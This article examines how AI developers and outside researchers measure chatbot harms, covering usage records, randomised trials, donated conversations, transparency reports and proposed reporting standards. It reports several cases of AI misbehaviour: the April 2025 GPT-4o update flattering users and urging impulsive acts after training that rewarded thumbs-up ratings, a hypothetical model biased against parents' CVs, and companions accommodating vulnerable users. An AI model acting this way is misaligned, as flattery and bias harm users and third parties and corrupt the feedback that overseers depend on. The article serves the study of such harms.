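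Dependence can stay hidden even from someone who reads every conversation, because contented users show no sign of it. In 2020 the app Replika used OpenAI's technology to offer people artificial friends, and many users fell in love with them. Their dependence became obvious when Replika began charging for erotic messages. Distraught users wrote on social media that they needed their companions to manage depression, anxiety and suicidal tendencies. Their earlier conversations may have looked like those of people who simply enjoyed the app.

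### Harm to people outside the conversation

Grok's sexualised images could harm the people they depicted even if those people had no xAI account. Researchers could at least find those images because they were public, but most decisions that people make with a chatbot's help are not public.

Suppose a manager pastes 40 CVs into a chatbot and asks for the best eight. The model tends to mark down applicants who have taken time off to raise children. The manager is pleased with the shortlist, the request breaks no rule, and the developer's software classifies it as recruitment. The 32 rejected applicants may never learn that a chatbot was involved, so they may never report it.

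The harm can grow when many managers rely on the same model, even if no single request becomes worse. Suppose a mother returning to work applies to ten firms and has a 20% chance of an interview at each. If the firms decide independently, she has about an 11% chance of getting no interviews. If all ten use the same model and it gives the same result every time, that chance is 80%. The model recommends 20% of such applicants in both cases, so the developer's totals would look the same even though the rejections in the second case fall on the same people.

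### Failures that users do not notice

Developers often look for problems in complaints, corrections and thumbs-down ratings. In *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) tried to estimate how many failures such signals miss. They had Claude Opus 4.6 look for failures in 100,000 English chatbot conversations from WildChat, a public dataset. It found failures in 63% of them. In 79% of the conversations with failures, the user gave no overt sign that anything was wrong. In 12% the failures were visible, and 9% were mixed.

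The most common pattern of invisible failure was that the user abruptly left. In another, the chatbot answered a slightly different question from the one the user meant, plausibly enough that neither mentioned the mismatch. In a third, the chatbot confidently gave a wrong answer and the user accepted it. Visible failures were most strongly associated with software development, where users can run the code and see it fail. A low complaint rate in another field may only mean that users cannot judge the answers.

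The 79% figure is uncertain for two reasons. First, about 63% of the conversations contained only one message from the user, who therefore had no chance to complain in the chat. Among longer conversations, the invisible share was 50%. Second, AI models assigned all the labels, and two models can agree and both be wrong. Claude and GPT-5.4 agreed on 94% of cases when both worked from the same summary of warning signs, but on 86% when they read the conversations themselves.

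WildChat's answers date from 2023 and 2024, so Potts and Sudhof also gave 2,000 of its prompts to four newer models. The failure rate fell from 41.7% to under 10%, and most of the remaining failures were still invisible. This is strong evidence that the newer models are better, but it reveals little about what users notice, because the original users never saw the new answers and could not have objected to them.

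A developer can find some of these failures in its records if it has a model capable enough to recognise a wrong answer. Claude Opus 4.6 was much more capable than the models it was checking. But a developer that monitors its best model has no more capable model to check it with, as Potts and Sudhof acknowledge.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Users may also like the behaviour that harms them. In April 2025 OpenAI was preparing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. Its engineers built many versions and kept the few that scored highest on tests of intelligence and safety. They then ran an A/B test, giving different versions to small groups of users and comparing their reactions. Users preferred the answers of a version known internally as HH and were more likely to return to it daily.

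The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought that HH, a new version of the chatbot's model, felt wrong. It praised users extravagantly and did too much to keep conversations going. OpenAI's release process included no test for such sycophancy, although Anthropic had developed one in 2022. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), which OpenAI published a week after the release, explains that the company released HH despite a few experts' unease because the results were good on everything it had measured.

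The update reached all users by Friday 25 April. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. Many users immediately complained that it flattered them absurdly. When one user mockingly proposed a café that served soggy cereal, ChatGPT replied that the idea "has potential". OpenAI later acknowledged that the update had also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. It studied early usage and feedback over the weekend and changed the model's standing instructions on Sunday night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, and it finished about a day later.

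OpenAI traced the problem partly to a training change that rewarded the model for answers users marked with a thumbs up. It believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check. Because users liked the flattering answers, daily use then rose in the A/B test, and the company mistook this for proof that people found the model helpful.

The conversations from the A/B test contained the flattery, so a classifier for sycophancy could have found it before the release, but OpenAI did not look for it. Public complaints exposed the problem within days because the flattery was so blatant. OpenAI restored the version from late March, which was milder but still too sycophantic, according to its chief executive, Sam Altman. That version remained the default until GPT-5 replaced it in August.

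### What would have happened without the model?

Even complete usage data does not show what people would have done without the chatbot. A student who asks for an explanation might otherwise have worked it out alone, asked a teacher or given up. Researchers can estimate the difference a tool makes with a randomised trial, in which they decide by lot who gets access and compare the groups. Three trials published in 2026 show that usage can be a poor predictor of the result.

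*The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, by Liu, Sweet and colleagues, describes a trial covering 2,379 students at the University of Maryland. In autumn 2025, the university gave 15 of 30 instructors a tutor based on GPT-4o to add to their courses. The other 15 taught the same or similar courses without it.

In *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*, Li, Bray and colleagues (2026) let instructors build their own tools, such as coaches that ask questions and role-play exercises with simulated clients. The researchers randomly assigned classes to start using the tools immediately or a term later, and measured learning mostly with supervised written exams.

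The remaining trial concerned misuse. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) had 153 people with little laboratory experience work for eight weeks on tasks that together model the production of a virus. Half could use only the internet, and the other half could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI with the safety classifiers turned off.

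| Trial | What the usage data would show | What the comparison showed |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Students asking for information, explanations or solutions, mostly near exams | Grades 0.37 standard deviations lower with the tutor, in sections of the same course |
| Li and colleagues | Students practising and asking for explanations | Exam scores 0.32 standard deviations higher with AI |
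| Hong and colleagues | Novices sending about 23 prompts a day during work that models making a virus | 5.2% completed the core tasks with AI, 6.6% without it |

A student in the middle of the class would drop to about the 36th percentile with a fall of 0.37 standard deviations, or move up to about the 63rd with a rise of 0.32. A usage report would probably count both groups of students under "tutoring".

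#### How far to trust the tutoring results

The Maryland result is weaker than it first appears, because only about 15% of the students with access ever used the tutor. Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, argues that a tool so few people used should have had almost no effect on the average grade. If those students accounted for the whole fall in the average grade, their grades would have had to drop by about 2.5 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the middle of the class to the bottom 1%.

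The tutor might have affected students who never opened it. Its users were more likely than non-users in the same classes to report asking their instructors fewer questions, and a class with fewer questions may be worse for everyone. Recorded participation in online course activities, such as discussions and quizzes, fell by 0.90 standard deviations. But there were only 30 instructors, so chance differences in how they taught and graded could also explain much of the result. Across all the courses, grades fell by 0.29 standard deviations, and the evidence for this was weaker. In *Maryland AI Research Raised More Questions Than Answers* (Palmer, 2026), the university's provost, a co-author of the study, said there were no clear findings.

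Li and colleagues' result comes from more classes and from exams that students took without AI, but its 95% interval is wide, from 0.06 to 0.59. Tool design may explain part of the difference between the trials. Maryland's tutor gave direct answers by default, and only two instructors had it set to guide students towards an answer at the end of the term. Most of Li's instructors made students attempt a problem first. Li's trial was too small to show which designs worked, and it mainly covered applied science and mathematics courses.

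The study also suggests that satisfaction can be a poor measure of benefit. Exam scores rose, but the researchers detected no change in students' engagement or course ratings. A developer with data only on engagement and ratings would have concluded that the tools had no effect.

#### Worrying questions that made little difference

In the biology trial, 4 of the 77 novices with AI completed the core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it. Hong and colleagues could check whether heavier users did better on only one task, because too few people succeeded at the others, and they found no significant difference. Yet the novices sent their models roughly 65,000 prompts in all, and a developer who saw those prompts on an ordinary service might reasonably have reported an alarming amount of dangerous use.

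The models may still have helped. So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The group with AI did better on four of the five tasks, although none of these differences was statistically significant. It also got further through the steps of most procedures. Pooling the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial also used models from mid-2025, and current ones are far more capable. The trial is some evidence that the danger is small, but it is better evidence that counting dangerous questions is a poor way to measure danger.

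### People and conversations missing from the data

No developer sees all AI use, so its own figures can be misleading. If a developer blocks a man's scam requests and he downloads a model to his own computer, where nobody counts his conversations, the developer's scam rate falls even though the number of scams stays the same.

Business use is another large gap in usage data. Maryland's students used GPT-4o through the university's course website, so they would not have appeared in OpenAI's study of ChatGPT, which covered only consumer plans. OpenAI keeps no content for some business customers. A customer may also have the most important information. The university had its students' grades, so unlike OpenAI, it could compare them with their use of the tutor.

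Many people also use several services. Palmer reports that Maryland's students had access to other AI tools, so those who ignored the university's tutor, and those in classes without it, may still have used AI to study. The trial therefore compared access to one more chatbot with an unknown amount of existing chatbot use.

When someone splits conversations between companies, each company may miss the pattern. If one of the novices in the biology trial had divided 23 daily prompts equally between three developers, each would have received about eight. A developer that investigated only accounts with more than ten such prompts a day would have missed that person. Adding companies' totals can also overcount people, because anyone who uses two services is counted twice. If two developers each reported a million distressed users, the actual number of people could be between one and two million.

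### Surveys linked to usage

A developer can survey users about their wellbeing and, with their consent, compare the answers with how they use its chatbot. In a project published in 2025, OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology analysed survey responses from more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed 981 people who used it daily for a month. People who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average, according to Khaleej Times. Their conversations also had more emotional content, sometimes including pet names for the chatbot.

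Usage records alone could not have shown that people who use chatbots more tend to be lonelier, but the link may exist because lonely people talk to chatbots more. Surveying the same people repeatedly helps, since researchers can check whether loneliness rose before or after use did. Repeated surveys still cannot rule out a separate cause, such as a bereavement that makes someone both lonelier and more inclined to chat.

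The same doubt applies when a tool appears to help. Jing Liu, who led the Maryland trial, also studied Goblins, a maths practice website with an AI tutor, among 6,000 pupils in Arizona. Those who solved at least two problems a week scored 0.11 standard deviations higher on a year-end test than similar pupils who used the site less or not at all. Barshay (2026) points out in *Same researcher, opposite results* that the more frequent users may have been more motivated and might have done as well without the site.

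Surveys also depend on who answers and what people can judge about themselves. In Li and colleagues' trial, 2,019 of the 4,898 students invited from classes with AI tools responded. Those who thought the tools had improved the course outnumbered those who thought they had made it worse by sixteen to one. But ordinary course ratings did not differ significantly between classes with and without the tools. People who are in hospital or have stopped using a chatbot are even less likely to answer a survey from the company that makes it.

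### Randomised trials

OpenAI and MIT's month-long study was a randomised trial as well as a survey. The researchers assigned people to text or voice versions of ChatGPT, and voice made no difference to their well-being. They did not assign how much people used ChatGPT, so the result about heavy users, like a survey result, cannot show cause.

Trials work well for common outcomes such as grades or loneliness, but detecting rare harms requires much larger trials. Suppose one person in a thousand would have a psychiatric crisis over some period without using a chatbot, and using one doubles the risk. Researchers would need about 23,500 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase. In a trial with 981 people, they would expect one or two cases in total.

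Developers are among the few organisations that could run trials on this scale, and in a sense they already do. OpenAI's test of HH assigned users to different models and compared their preferences and return visits. If OpenAI had also asked the users a month later about their sleep, their friendships and any decisions they regretted, it could have measured some of the effects of flattery. That would have meant delaying the release and raised the question of whether users had agreed to take part in an experiment on their well-being.

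Some trials would be unethical at any size, such as one that assigned suicidal people to a chatbot the researchers expected to be worse for them. Trial results also go out of date quickly. The Maryland trial ended in December 2025 and its results came out the following October, more than a year after GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o as ChatGPT's default.

### Side-effect reports, as for medicines

Drug regulators face a similar problem. A clinical trial with a few thousand patients will usually miss a side effect that affects one in 50,000, and sales figures don't show what happened to the people who took the drug. Britain set up its Yellow Card scheme in 1964, after the sedative thalidomide caused severe birth defects in thousands of children. Doctors, and now patients, can use it to report a suspected side effect without proving that the drug caused it.

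Since many people never report side effects, regulators cannot calculate how common one is from the number of reports. They look for pairs of a drug and a side effect that are reported unusually often. Suppose a similar scheme for chatbots receives 1,000 reports about one model, including 30 that mention delusions, and 20,000 reports about other models, including 100 that mention them. Delusions then appear in 3% of the reports about the first model, six times the 0.5% share for the others. This difference is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove harm, because a newspaper story about delusions could have prompted people to report them for that model in particular.

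OpenAI received something like these reports by accident. In March 2025, before the HH update, Altman and other leaders began to get emails from people who said ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was revealing mysteries of the universe. Altman asked colleagues to look into it, and Jason Kwon, the company's strategy chief, later said that this was how the company learned of the new behaviour.

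Those users were not complaining and would probably not have filled in a form to report side effects. Relatives, teachers and doctors may be better placed to recognise this kind of harm. They can also report events a developer never sees, such as a hospital admission or a lost job. A psychiatrist who asks new patients about chatbots could notice a pattern across several companies' products, including models that people run on their own computers.

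Chatbots would be harder to monitor this way than medicines. A packet of pills has a name, a dose and a batch number, but users knew both HH and the version it replaced as "GPT-4o". A report would need the date and, if possible, the exact version, which the developer would have to supply. The scheme would also miss people who don't know they were harmed, such as the mother whose CV a chatbot marked down and anyone who still believes a wrong answer.

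## What do company reports leave out, and can outsiders check them?

AI companies publish a lot about how people use their products, but little of it would help a reader measure harm. Balayn and colleagues reviewed 111 public documents from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI (AI2). These included marketing pages, developer guides, usage policies, model documentation and research reports. For each document, the researchers recorded what it disclosed about use, such as who the users were and what they wanted, and what evidence the company had for it. Only 11 drew on a large-scale analysis of usage records, while interviews and small user studies were more common.

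### Claims without a method

In 34% of the documents, the company gave no method for its claims, though readers could sometimes infer one. In another 18%, the company described its method ambiguously. Marketing material was the least clear, with no method given in 36% of cases and an ambiguous description in 25%.

The companies also wrote more about what people could do with their products than about what people did. Averaged over the researchers' questions, 61% of documents covered potential use and 51% covered actual use. For the questions about what people do with a system, why and how, the figures were 80% and 39%. A hurried reader can mistake potential use for actual use. For example, Google announced that its research assistant NotebookLM was available in more than 200 countries and territories. That is the number of places where people can use it, and some of those places may have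 hardly any users.

Some claims went further than the data allowed. Anthropic estimated that 33% of conversations on Claude Code, its programming tool, served startups and 13% served large companies. Its data did not include employer size, so the estimate relied on guesses from the conversations. Most studies that observed people directly covered only a single session or a few days, which is too short to show a habit forming.

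Several documents described deliberate misuse by adversaries, but none covered unintentionally harmful use by ordinary people, such as a parent asking for a child's dose of medicine and trusting a wrong answer. Narayanan and Kapoor asked for figures on this kind of overreliance in 2023. The gap has narrowed a little since the review, which targeted models up to GPT-4o and Claude 4. OpenAI published figures on users in distress with an update to GPT-5, and Anthropic published a study of disempowerment in 2026.

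Balayn and colleagues chose the documents for their variety, so the percentages would probably change with a different selection. The team, three of whose five members work at Microsoft, found that Microsoft tended to share more than Meta or AI2. They have published their annotations, so anyone can check them for favouritism.

### Falling transparency scores

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers on a 100-point scale for how much they disclose about building their models, the models' properties and what happens after release. The average score was about 40, down from 58 in 2024. Usage data was among the topics they disclosed least about, along with training data, computing power and the models' economic effects.

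| Companies | Average score out of 100 |
|---|---|
| IBM, Writer, AI21 Labs | 78 |
| Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta, Alibaba | 36 |
| Mistral, Midjourney, xAI | 15 |

The three most open companies sell mainly to other businesses, while the developers of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are in the middle group. Wan and colleagues suspect that the large companies want to avoid an embarrassing rank but gain little from a high one.

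From 2024 to 2025, Mistral's score fell by 37 points, Meta's by 29 and OpenAI's by 14, while Google, Anthropic and Amazon each lost 6 points or fewer. Part of the drop probably comes from a harder test. The 2025 edition, which also graded Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time, added new criteria, including some on usage data and on monitoring models after release. Every company in the 2024 edition submitted its own report, but in 2025 six of the 13 companies, including Anthropic and Mistral, did not. The researchers searched for those companies' information themselves, and companies that prepare their own reports tend to score higher. Some of the decline does reflect less disclosure. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed the computing power and energy used for its model in 2024 but not in 2025.

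The index measures how much a company discloses, not whether the disclosure is accurate, so a developer that publishes a badly inflated count of harmful conversations could score as well as one that publishes an accurate count.

### What the choice of subject leaves out

A company can publish accurate figures and still leave out most of what people do. Anthropic (2025) launched its Economic Index to study AI's effects on labour markets and the economy, so its early reports analysed conversations as work. This is sensible for studying jobs but doesn't show much about harm, because people seldom express delusions or suicidal thoughts to a chatbot as part of their job.

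Such a filter can have a large effect. In June 2025, 73% of messages on ChatGPT's consumer plans were not for work. Suppose 1% of those messages showed some sign of distress, compared with 0.1% of work messages. The overall rate would be 0.76%, but an analyst who kept only the work messages would find 0.1% and might conclude that distress was rare.

Anthropic (2026) widened the index in the January edition by reporting whether people used Claude for personal, educational or work purposes. The index also covers traffic that OpenAI's main study left out. According to The Decoder's *New data from OpenAI and Anthropic show how people actually use ChatGPT*, the September 2025 edition combined a million conversations from one week on Claude.ai with a million records from businesses and programmers using Claude through its API.

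OpenAI's figures have the opposite gap. Its Signals project publishes data on ChatGPT use at work, most recently for September 2026, but only from individual plans. OpenAI warns that the data probably understate business and technical use because they exclude customers on enterprise plans and users of its programming tool, Codex.

Company reports leave out other subjects altogether. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* compared the main company reports and found that the AI developers did not estimate how much political conversation their chatbots have. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) says that recent company reports never mention erotic or pornographic content. Anthropic's 2025 study of emotional support, however, found that romantic and sexual roleplay made up less than 0.1% of conversations.

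David Deming, an economist who helped write OpenAI's study of ChatGPT, is less worried. In *I read the AI usage reports*, he finds that the studies from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agree far more than they differ. Their agreement is reassuring about common uses such as writing and looking things up, but it is weaker evidence about harm, because the studies could all be wrong if they leave out the same people. For example, if every company excludes accounts it has banned, every company will undercount misuse.

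*Worker AI Use Logs Correlate 0.11 With Actual Tasks* (Voss, 2026) describes a working paper by Bick and colleagues that compared surveys of workers with chat records from OpenAI and Microsoft. The tasks in the two sources matched poorly, with a correlation as low as 0.10, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no relationship. The records showed no use for directing an organisation's operations, a category that covers 43% of workers.

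The surveys are not necessarily right. A manager who pastes in a memo and asks for a shorter version may say in a survey that she used AI to run her department, while a classifier that reads only the conversation will label the task as editing. Both descriptions are reasonable, but a reader who wants to know how AI is affecting management would draw opposite conclusions from them.

### Pooling conversations from outside the companies

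Outsiders can also collect conversations without a company's help. Anka Reuel, a computer scientist at Stanford, helps lead the AI Observatory, a public platform that does this on a fairly large scale. In *We still don't know how people are really using AI*, Guo quotes her as saying of the companies' figures, "There is no independent source to corroborate it."

Reuel and her colleagues, including Shayne Longpre of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, combined seven datasets that earlier researchers had gathered with users' consent. The combined data cover 24,521 conversations from 2023 to 2025 between about 5,000 people and 52 models, including versions of ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok. Guo reports that company studies tended to miss subtle differences between models, and even within a single model. With an outside collection, researchers can apply the same categories to every company's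 chatbot. OpenAI and Anthropic each use their own categories, which is one reason readers cannot compare their figures.

The collection is far too small to measure rare harms. If a harm occurred in one conversation in a thousand, it would appear about 25 times in the collection, or once for every two models. The average model has about 470 conversations, and even if researchers found no case of a harm among them, the true rate for that model could still be as high as 0.6%. On a service with 100 million conversations a day, that would be 600,000 conversations a day.

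Combining datasets also does not make them representative. Each of the seven recruited people differently, so an apparent difference between two models may reflect a difference between the people who supplied the conversations. OpenAI's researchers could draw a random sample of 1.1 million conversations from their consumer service, apart from the groups they excluded. Outsiders can neither draw such a sample nor inspect the company's, so they have to rely on less representative data that they can inspect.

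### WildChat and ShareChat

The best-known public collection is WildChat, which the studies of classifiers and invisible failures described earlier use throughout. Its creators offer free access to OpenAI's models on a website that doesn't require an OpenAI account. A notice warns visitors that their conversations may become public. The original version has 1,039,785 conversations from April 2023 to May 2024, according to Potts and Sudhof. A later version runs to July 2025.

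Anyone can read the WildChat conversations and check their labels, which is impossible with company data. But the people who use the site are unusual. *AI Fiction in the Wild* cites research that found many more heavy users in WildChat than in a random sample of conversations with Microsoft's Bing Copilot. The site doesn't require an account, so it may also attract people who don't want their requests linked to their names.

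*Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) reports that the public release of the later version has 3.2 million conversations. The dataset's creators had removed another 1.54 million that they classed as toxic, about a third of everything they had collected. A researcher who used the public release to estimate how often people make abusive or sexual requests would underestimate the rate, because most such requests had already been removed.

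The researchers then removed exact duplicates, conversations already in the original version and everything not in English. A final filter for frequently repeated wording removed 76% of the remaining conversations, leaving 248,000 of about a million. Counting every conversation would therefore mostly mean counting the same few requests repeatedly. Potts and Sudhof filtered differently for their study of invisible failures, dropping conversations tagged as explicit or as attempts to get round a model's safeguards.

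Researchers built ShareChat by collecting conversations that users of ChatGPT, Claude and other services had chosen to share through public links. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) counts 129,584 conversations in the version it examined.

| Service | Conversations in ShareChat | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 94,086 | 73% |
| Perplexity | 14,612 | 11% |
| Grok | 13,149 | 10% |
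| Gemini | 6,826 | 5% |
| Claude | 911 | 0.7% |

People probably share chats that are funny, useful or outrageous. Hardly anyone would publish a request for help with a scam, and someone in a crisis has good reason to keep the conversation private. The 911 Claude conversations are also too few to study any but the most common uses.

The two collections show very different rates of toxicity. WildChat classed about a third of the conversations in its later collection as toxic, while 7–10% of ShareChat's conversations contained toxic messages from users, depending on the software. The definitions of toxicity differ, and so do the users and their reasons for being in each collection. Neither figure estimates the rate of toxicity across ChatGPT as a whole.

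Publishing conversations also risks exposing private information. WildChat's creators ran software to remove names, email addresses and similar details, but researchers later found sensitive information still in the data. Visitors had agreed to publication, but a visitor who pasted in a friend's message had no right to agree on the friend's behalf.

### Donated conversations

Researchers can instead ask people to share their account histories. This has become much more common in the past year, and the largest project now has a sample comparable in size to the companies' samples.

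The EU's data protection law lets people obtain a copy of the data a company holds on them. For *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026), 300 people used this right and gave their copies to the researchers. *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand* (2026) relied on Americans whom the company Measure Protocol recruited and paid for their ChatGPT and Gemini histories. Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt* follows a panel of 73,852 people in the United States who shared a year of ChatGPT conversations.

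| Project | People in the analysis | What they shared | Average per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Bowling with ChatGPT* | 300 | 825,000 interactions | 2,750 |
| *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand* | 2,626 | More than 1.1 million prompts | About 420 |
| Rutgers University | 65,689 adults | 3.4 million conversations | About 52 |

These histories can show things that company reports usually don't. Researchers can follow one person over months. *Bowling with ChatGPT* did this and found that participants increasingly brought health and mental health questions to the chatbot. A panel that covers both ChatGPT and Gemini can also show when someone divides a problem between them, which neither OpenAI nor Google can see alone.

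Researchers may also know more about who the users are. A Rutgers University study found that mothers asked about a child's health 2.6 times as often as fathers did. Balayn and colleagues found that company documents uncommonly combine information about uses and users in this way. Only 55% of the documents that described what people used AI for also described who those people were.

The Rutgers panel fills one gap in company reporting with an estimate that 7.8% of conversations involve politics, government or law. It is also large enough to measure fairly rare behaviour. Users asked for evidence in 0.22% of political conversations, which would be nearly 600 cases.

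Some of its results depend heavily on the method. Health was the main subject of 10.2% of conversations, but the figure was 22% when the researchers used a classifier to find any health conversation and included emotional support. Emotional support made up a fifth of those, or about 4.4% of all conversations. OpenAI's study put relationships and personal reflection at 1.9% of messages. The two figures do not contradict each other, since they cover different countries, periods, categories and units. But a reader who had seen only OpenAI's figure would have had no reason to wonder how much it depended on such choices.

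#### Who agrees to share?

All three projects depend on volunteers, and people with something to hide are less likely to volunteer. Suppose researchers invite 100,000 users, of whom 200 have asked a chatbot for help with a scam. If 10% of the others agree to share their histories but only 1% of the scammers do, the panel will have 9,980 ordinary users and 2 scammers. The researchers would measure a rate of 0.02%, a tenth of the true rate. Adjusting the panel to match the age and sex of all users would not help, because scammers of every age and sex would be less likely to volunteer.

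Volunteers can also delete conversations before sharing the rest. If they know that researchers will read their future chats, they may ask awkward questions elsewhere.

The problem is worst for the services that cause some of the most concern. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026) studied how AI companions respond to vulnerable users, using 553 conversations donated by users of Replika and Character.AI. After the researchers removed conversations that were too short and roleplay unconnected with the user's real life, 145 remained. They acknowledge that users chose what to share. A sample this size can show how a companion sometimes behaves, but even if it contained no dangerous answers, they could still occur in up to 2% of similar conversations.

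Volunteers could help test a company's figures on less secret behaviour. If the Rutgers panel resembled ChatGPT's users as a whole and all its adults were active, OpenAI's figure of 0.15% would mean that about 99 of those adults showed signs of suicidal planning or intent in a given week. Chance alone could move that number by about 20 in either direction. A count of 200, under the same definition, would suggest that OpenAI's classifier had missed half the cases or that the panel was unusual.

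With the volunteers' permission, OpenAI could also run its classifier on their accounts while independent clinicians read the same conversations. Comparing the results would give an outside estimate of the classifier's error rate on real private chats, a figure OpenAI has not published. The researchers would have to pick volunteers likely to have relevant conversations, because a thousand random users would include only one or two cases a week.

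### Anthropic's pilot with outside researchers

Studying a company's full traffic still requires the company's cooperation. *Grounding AI Policy* (2024), from the digital rights nonprofit Center for Democracy and Technology, observed that many companies let researchers test their products for harmful uses but told them nothing about how people actually used those products. Without this information, policymakers cannot tell which harms are common and may never hear of harms that nobody thought to test for. The paper also sets out the main objections to sharing chat logs, which are that people enter private information they do not expect anyone else to see and that the logs may reveal trade secrets.

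In spring 2026, Anthropic tried to address these objections by letting three outside teams use Anthropic Insights to study their own questions (Anthropic, 2026). The tool has Claude read conversations and describe them in groups. Anthropic believes these were the first public, independent studies of an AI company's usage data by outside researchers.

The teams came from Stanford University, the University of Oxford and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. They chose the questions and designed the studies. Anthropic's staff helped them phrase the questions so the tool could handle them. The company's lawyers and privacy team reviewed the final versions. Each team then received results from about 250,000 conversations in April and May 2026. Stanford and Oxford studied ordinary chats, and METR studied programming sessions in Claude Code.

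A company might not have looked for some of the early results. The Stanford team found that in over half of the conversations, people handed Claude consequential work, meaning work that affects others or is hard to undo, although earlier research had suggested that people mostly kept such tasks for themselves. People were most likely to bring Claude such work when they wanted professional guidance, especially on law or money. In nearly three-quarters of conversations, people set the direction and Claude assisted.

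The Oxford team found that users tended to push back in conversations where Claude refused or disagreed, and to be more positive where Claude was warm. Claude's behavior could have caused the users' behavior, or the reverse. METR estimated how much time Claude saves on programming tasks by comparing how long the tasks took with Claude to Claude's guesses of how long they would have taken without it. Its preliminary finding is that newer models save more time. Because this method relies on Claude's judgement of its own usefulness, METR checked the guesses against known completion times from an earlier study of programmers, and the two were correlated.

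None of the teams tried to measure how common a harm was. The Stanford result on legal and financial questions suggests where mistakes would matter most, but not how often Claude made them.

#### How independent were the teams?

The agreements protected the teams' freedom to publish findings that were inconvenient for Anthropic. The company could review the work on only four grounds: users' privacy, information that could help people break its rules, its own confidential information, and accuracy. When the teams shared their drafts, about 60 days after receiving the data, Anthropic asked them to correct some of their descriptions of the tool.

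In other respects Anthropic kept control. It picked groups that had skills it lacked, but also ones with which it had "existing relationships". It paid for the analysis, drew the samples and ran the tool on its own servers. It also left out customers on Team and Enterprise plans and everyone who uses Claude through the API. For Claude Code, it included only people who had agreed to let it train models on their data.

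Staff read every group description before passing it on, and Anthropic's Societal Impacts team made the final decision on what to share. Anthropic edited or removed a small part of each team's results.

| Team | Share of groups edited or removed | Share of conversations in those groups |
|---|---|---|
| Stanford | 1.9% | 4.28% |
| Oxford | 3.33% | 3.85% |
| METR | 1.8% | 2.96% |

The Oxford figures do not include the question whose answers Anthropic withheld entirely over its wording.

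Anthropic's stated rule was to share what people tried to do and withhold only descriptions of how they got round Claude's safeguards. It gave the teams a reason for each change. The rule is sensible, since publishing a working trick would help others repeat it. But the 3–4% of conversations affected is a lot compared with the rates of rarer harms. Anthropic's own study, for example, found severe potential to distort a user's beliefs in 0.076% of conversations. Outsiders cannot tell how many conversations in the withheld groups really involved an attempt to evade the safeguards, because a group's description may fit its worst conversations better than the rest.

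The teams could not find most errors in the results they did receive, because neither they nor Anthropic's research staff could open a conversation to check a group's description. Testing the questions on WildChat beforehand had not caught every problem.

Anthropic's partners could define the categories but could not examine its systems, so if Anthropic had drawn a faulty sample, all three teams would have unknowingly carried the fault into their results. Ernst & Young, by contrast, could examine Meta's systems but gave no opinion on Meta's definitions and labels.

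Anthropic's own economists had also been studying programming with Claude, so comparing their study with METR's project may provide a partial check. If the two reach different conclusions from similar data, readers will at least learn that the answer depends on who does the analysis. Anthropic has also published the results that each team received, so others can test the teams' interpretations.

Anthropic found the pilot slow and expensive, and has not decided how far to expand it. It is asking researchers to describe what they would study. Anthropic also gives its safety staff totals on any misuse found with the tool, so an outside study may lead to enforcement that the researchers never learn about.

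### Questions that companies have to answer

Outside researchers depend on volunteers or on an invitation, but a regulator may be able to require companies to provide information. On 16 October 2025, Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, sent legal notices to the companies behind four AI companion services: Chai, Character.AI, Chub AI and Nomi. According to eSafety's *Findings from transparency notices on AI companion apps*, each company had to describe in detail how it had protected children between July and September 2025 and answer specific questions about its safety systems and processes.

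eSafety's notices reached companies that had not volunteered to report, in a part of the industry that researchers have had to study through a few hundred donated conversations. eSafety also questioned four competitors at once about a fixed period, which makes it harder for one company to choose a flattering month or skip an awkward subject. The answers are still the companies' own descriptions, so eSafety would have to test a service or examine the records behind the answers to find out whether a safety system worked as described.

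## What should developers be required to report?

eSafety wrote its own questions for the four companion services. If every regulator did the same, developers would answer overlapping questions in dozens of formats, and readers still could not compare one company with another. In 2024 Bommasani and colleagues proposed a single standard report instead, hoping to make regular reporting a habit while the industry was young.

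### A standard report for every developer

The researchers looked at what social media reports had done well and badly, and drew six principles from them.

| Principle | What it requires | Problem it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Centralisation | One report in a predictable place | Readers have to hunt through blog posts, policies and model cards |
| Structure | Fixed sections that answer set questions | Readers cannot tell what a report ought to contain |
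| Context | Explanations of the figures, such as what counts as a user | Readers from outside the industry misunderstand them |
| Independent specification | Someone other than the company decides what goes in | Companies report on the subjects that suit them |
| Standardisation | Every company reports the same items in the same form | Readers cannot compare companies or add up their figures |
| Methodology | The company explains how it calculated each figure | Different methods give different answers to the same question |

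Social media reports meet the first three principles to varying degrees but generally not the other three. OpenAI's October 2025 figures on users in distress had the same weaknesses. OpenAI chose its own categories, other developers did not use them, and OpenAI left out its classifiers' error rates.

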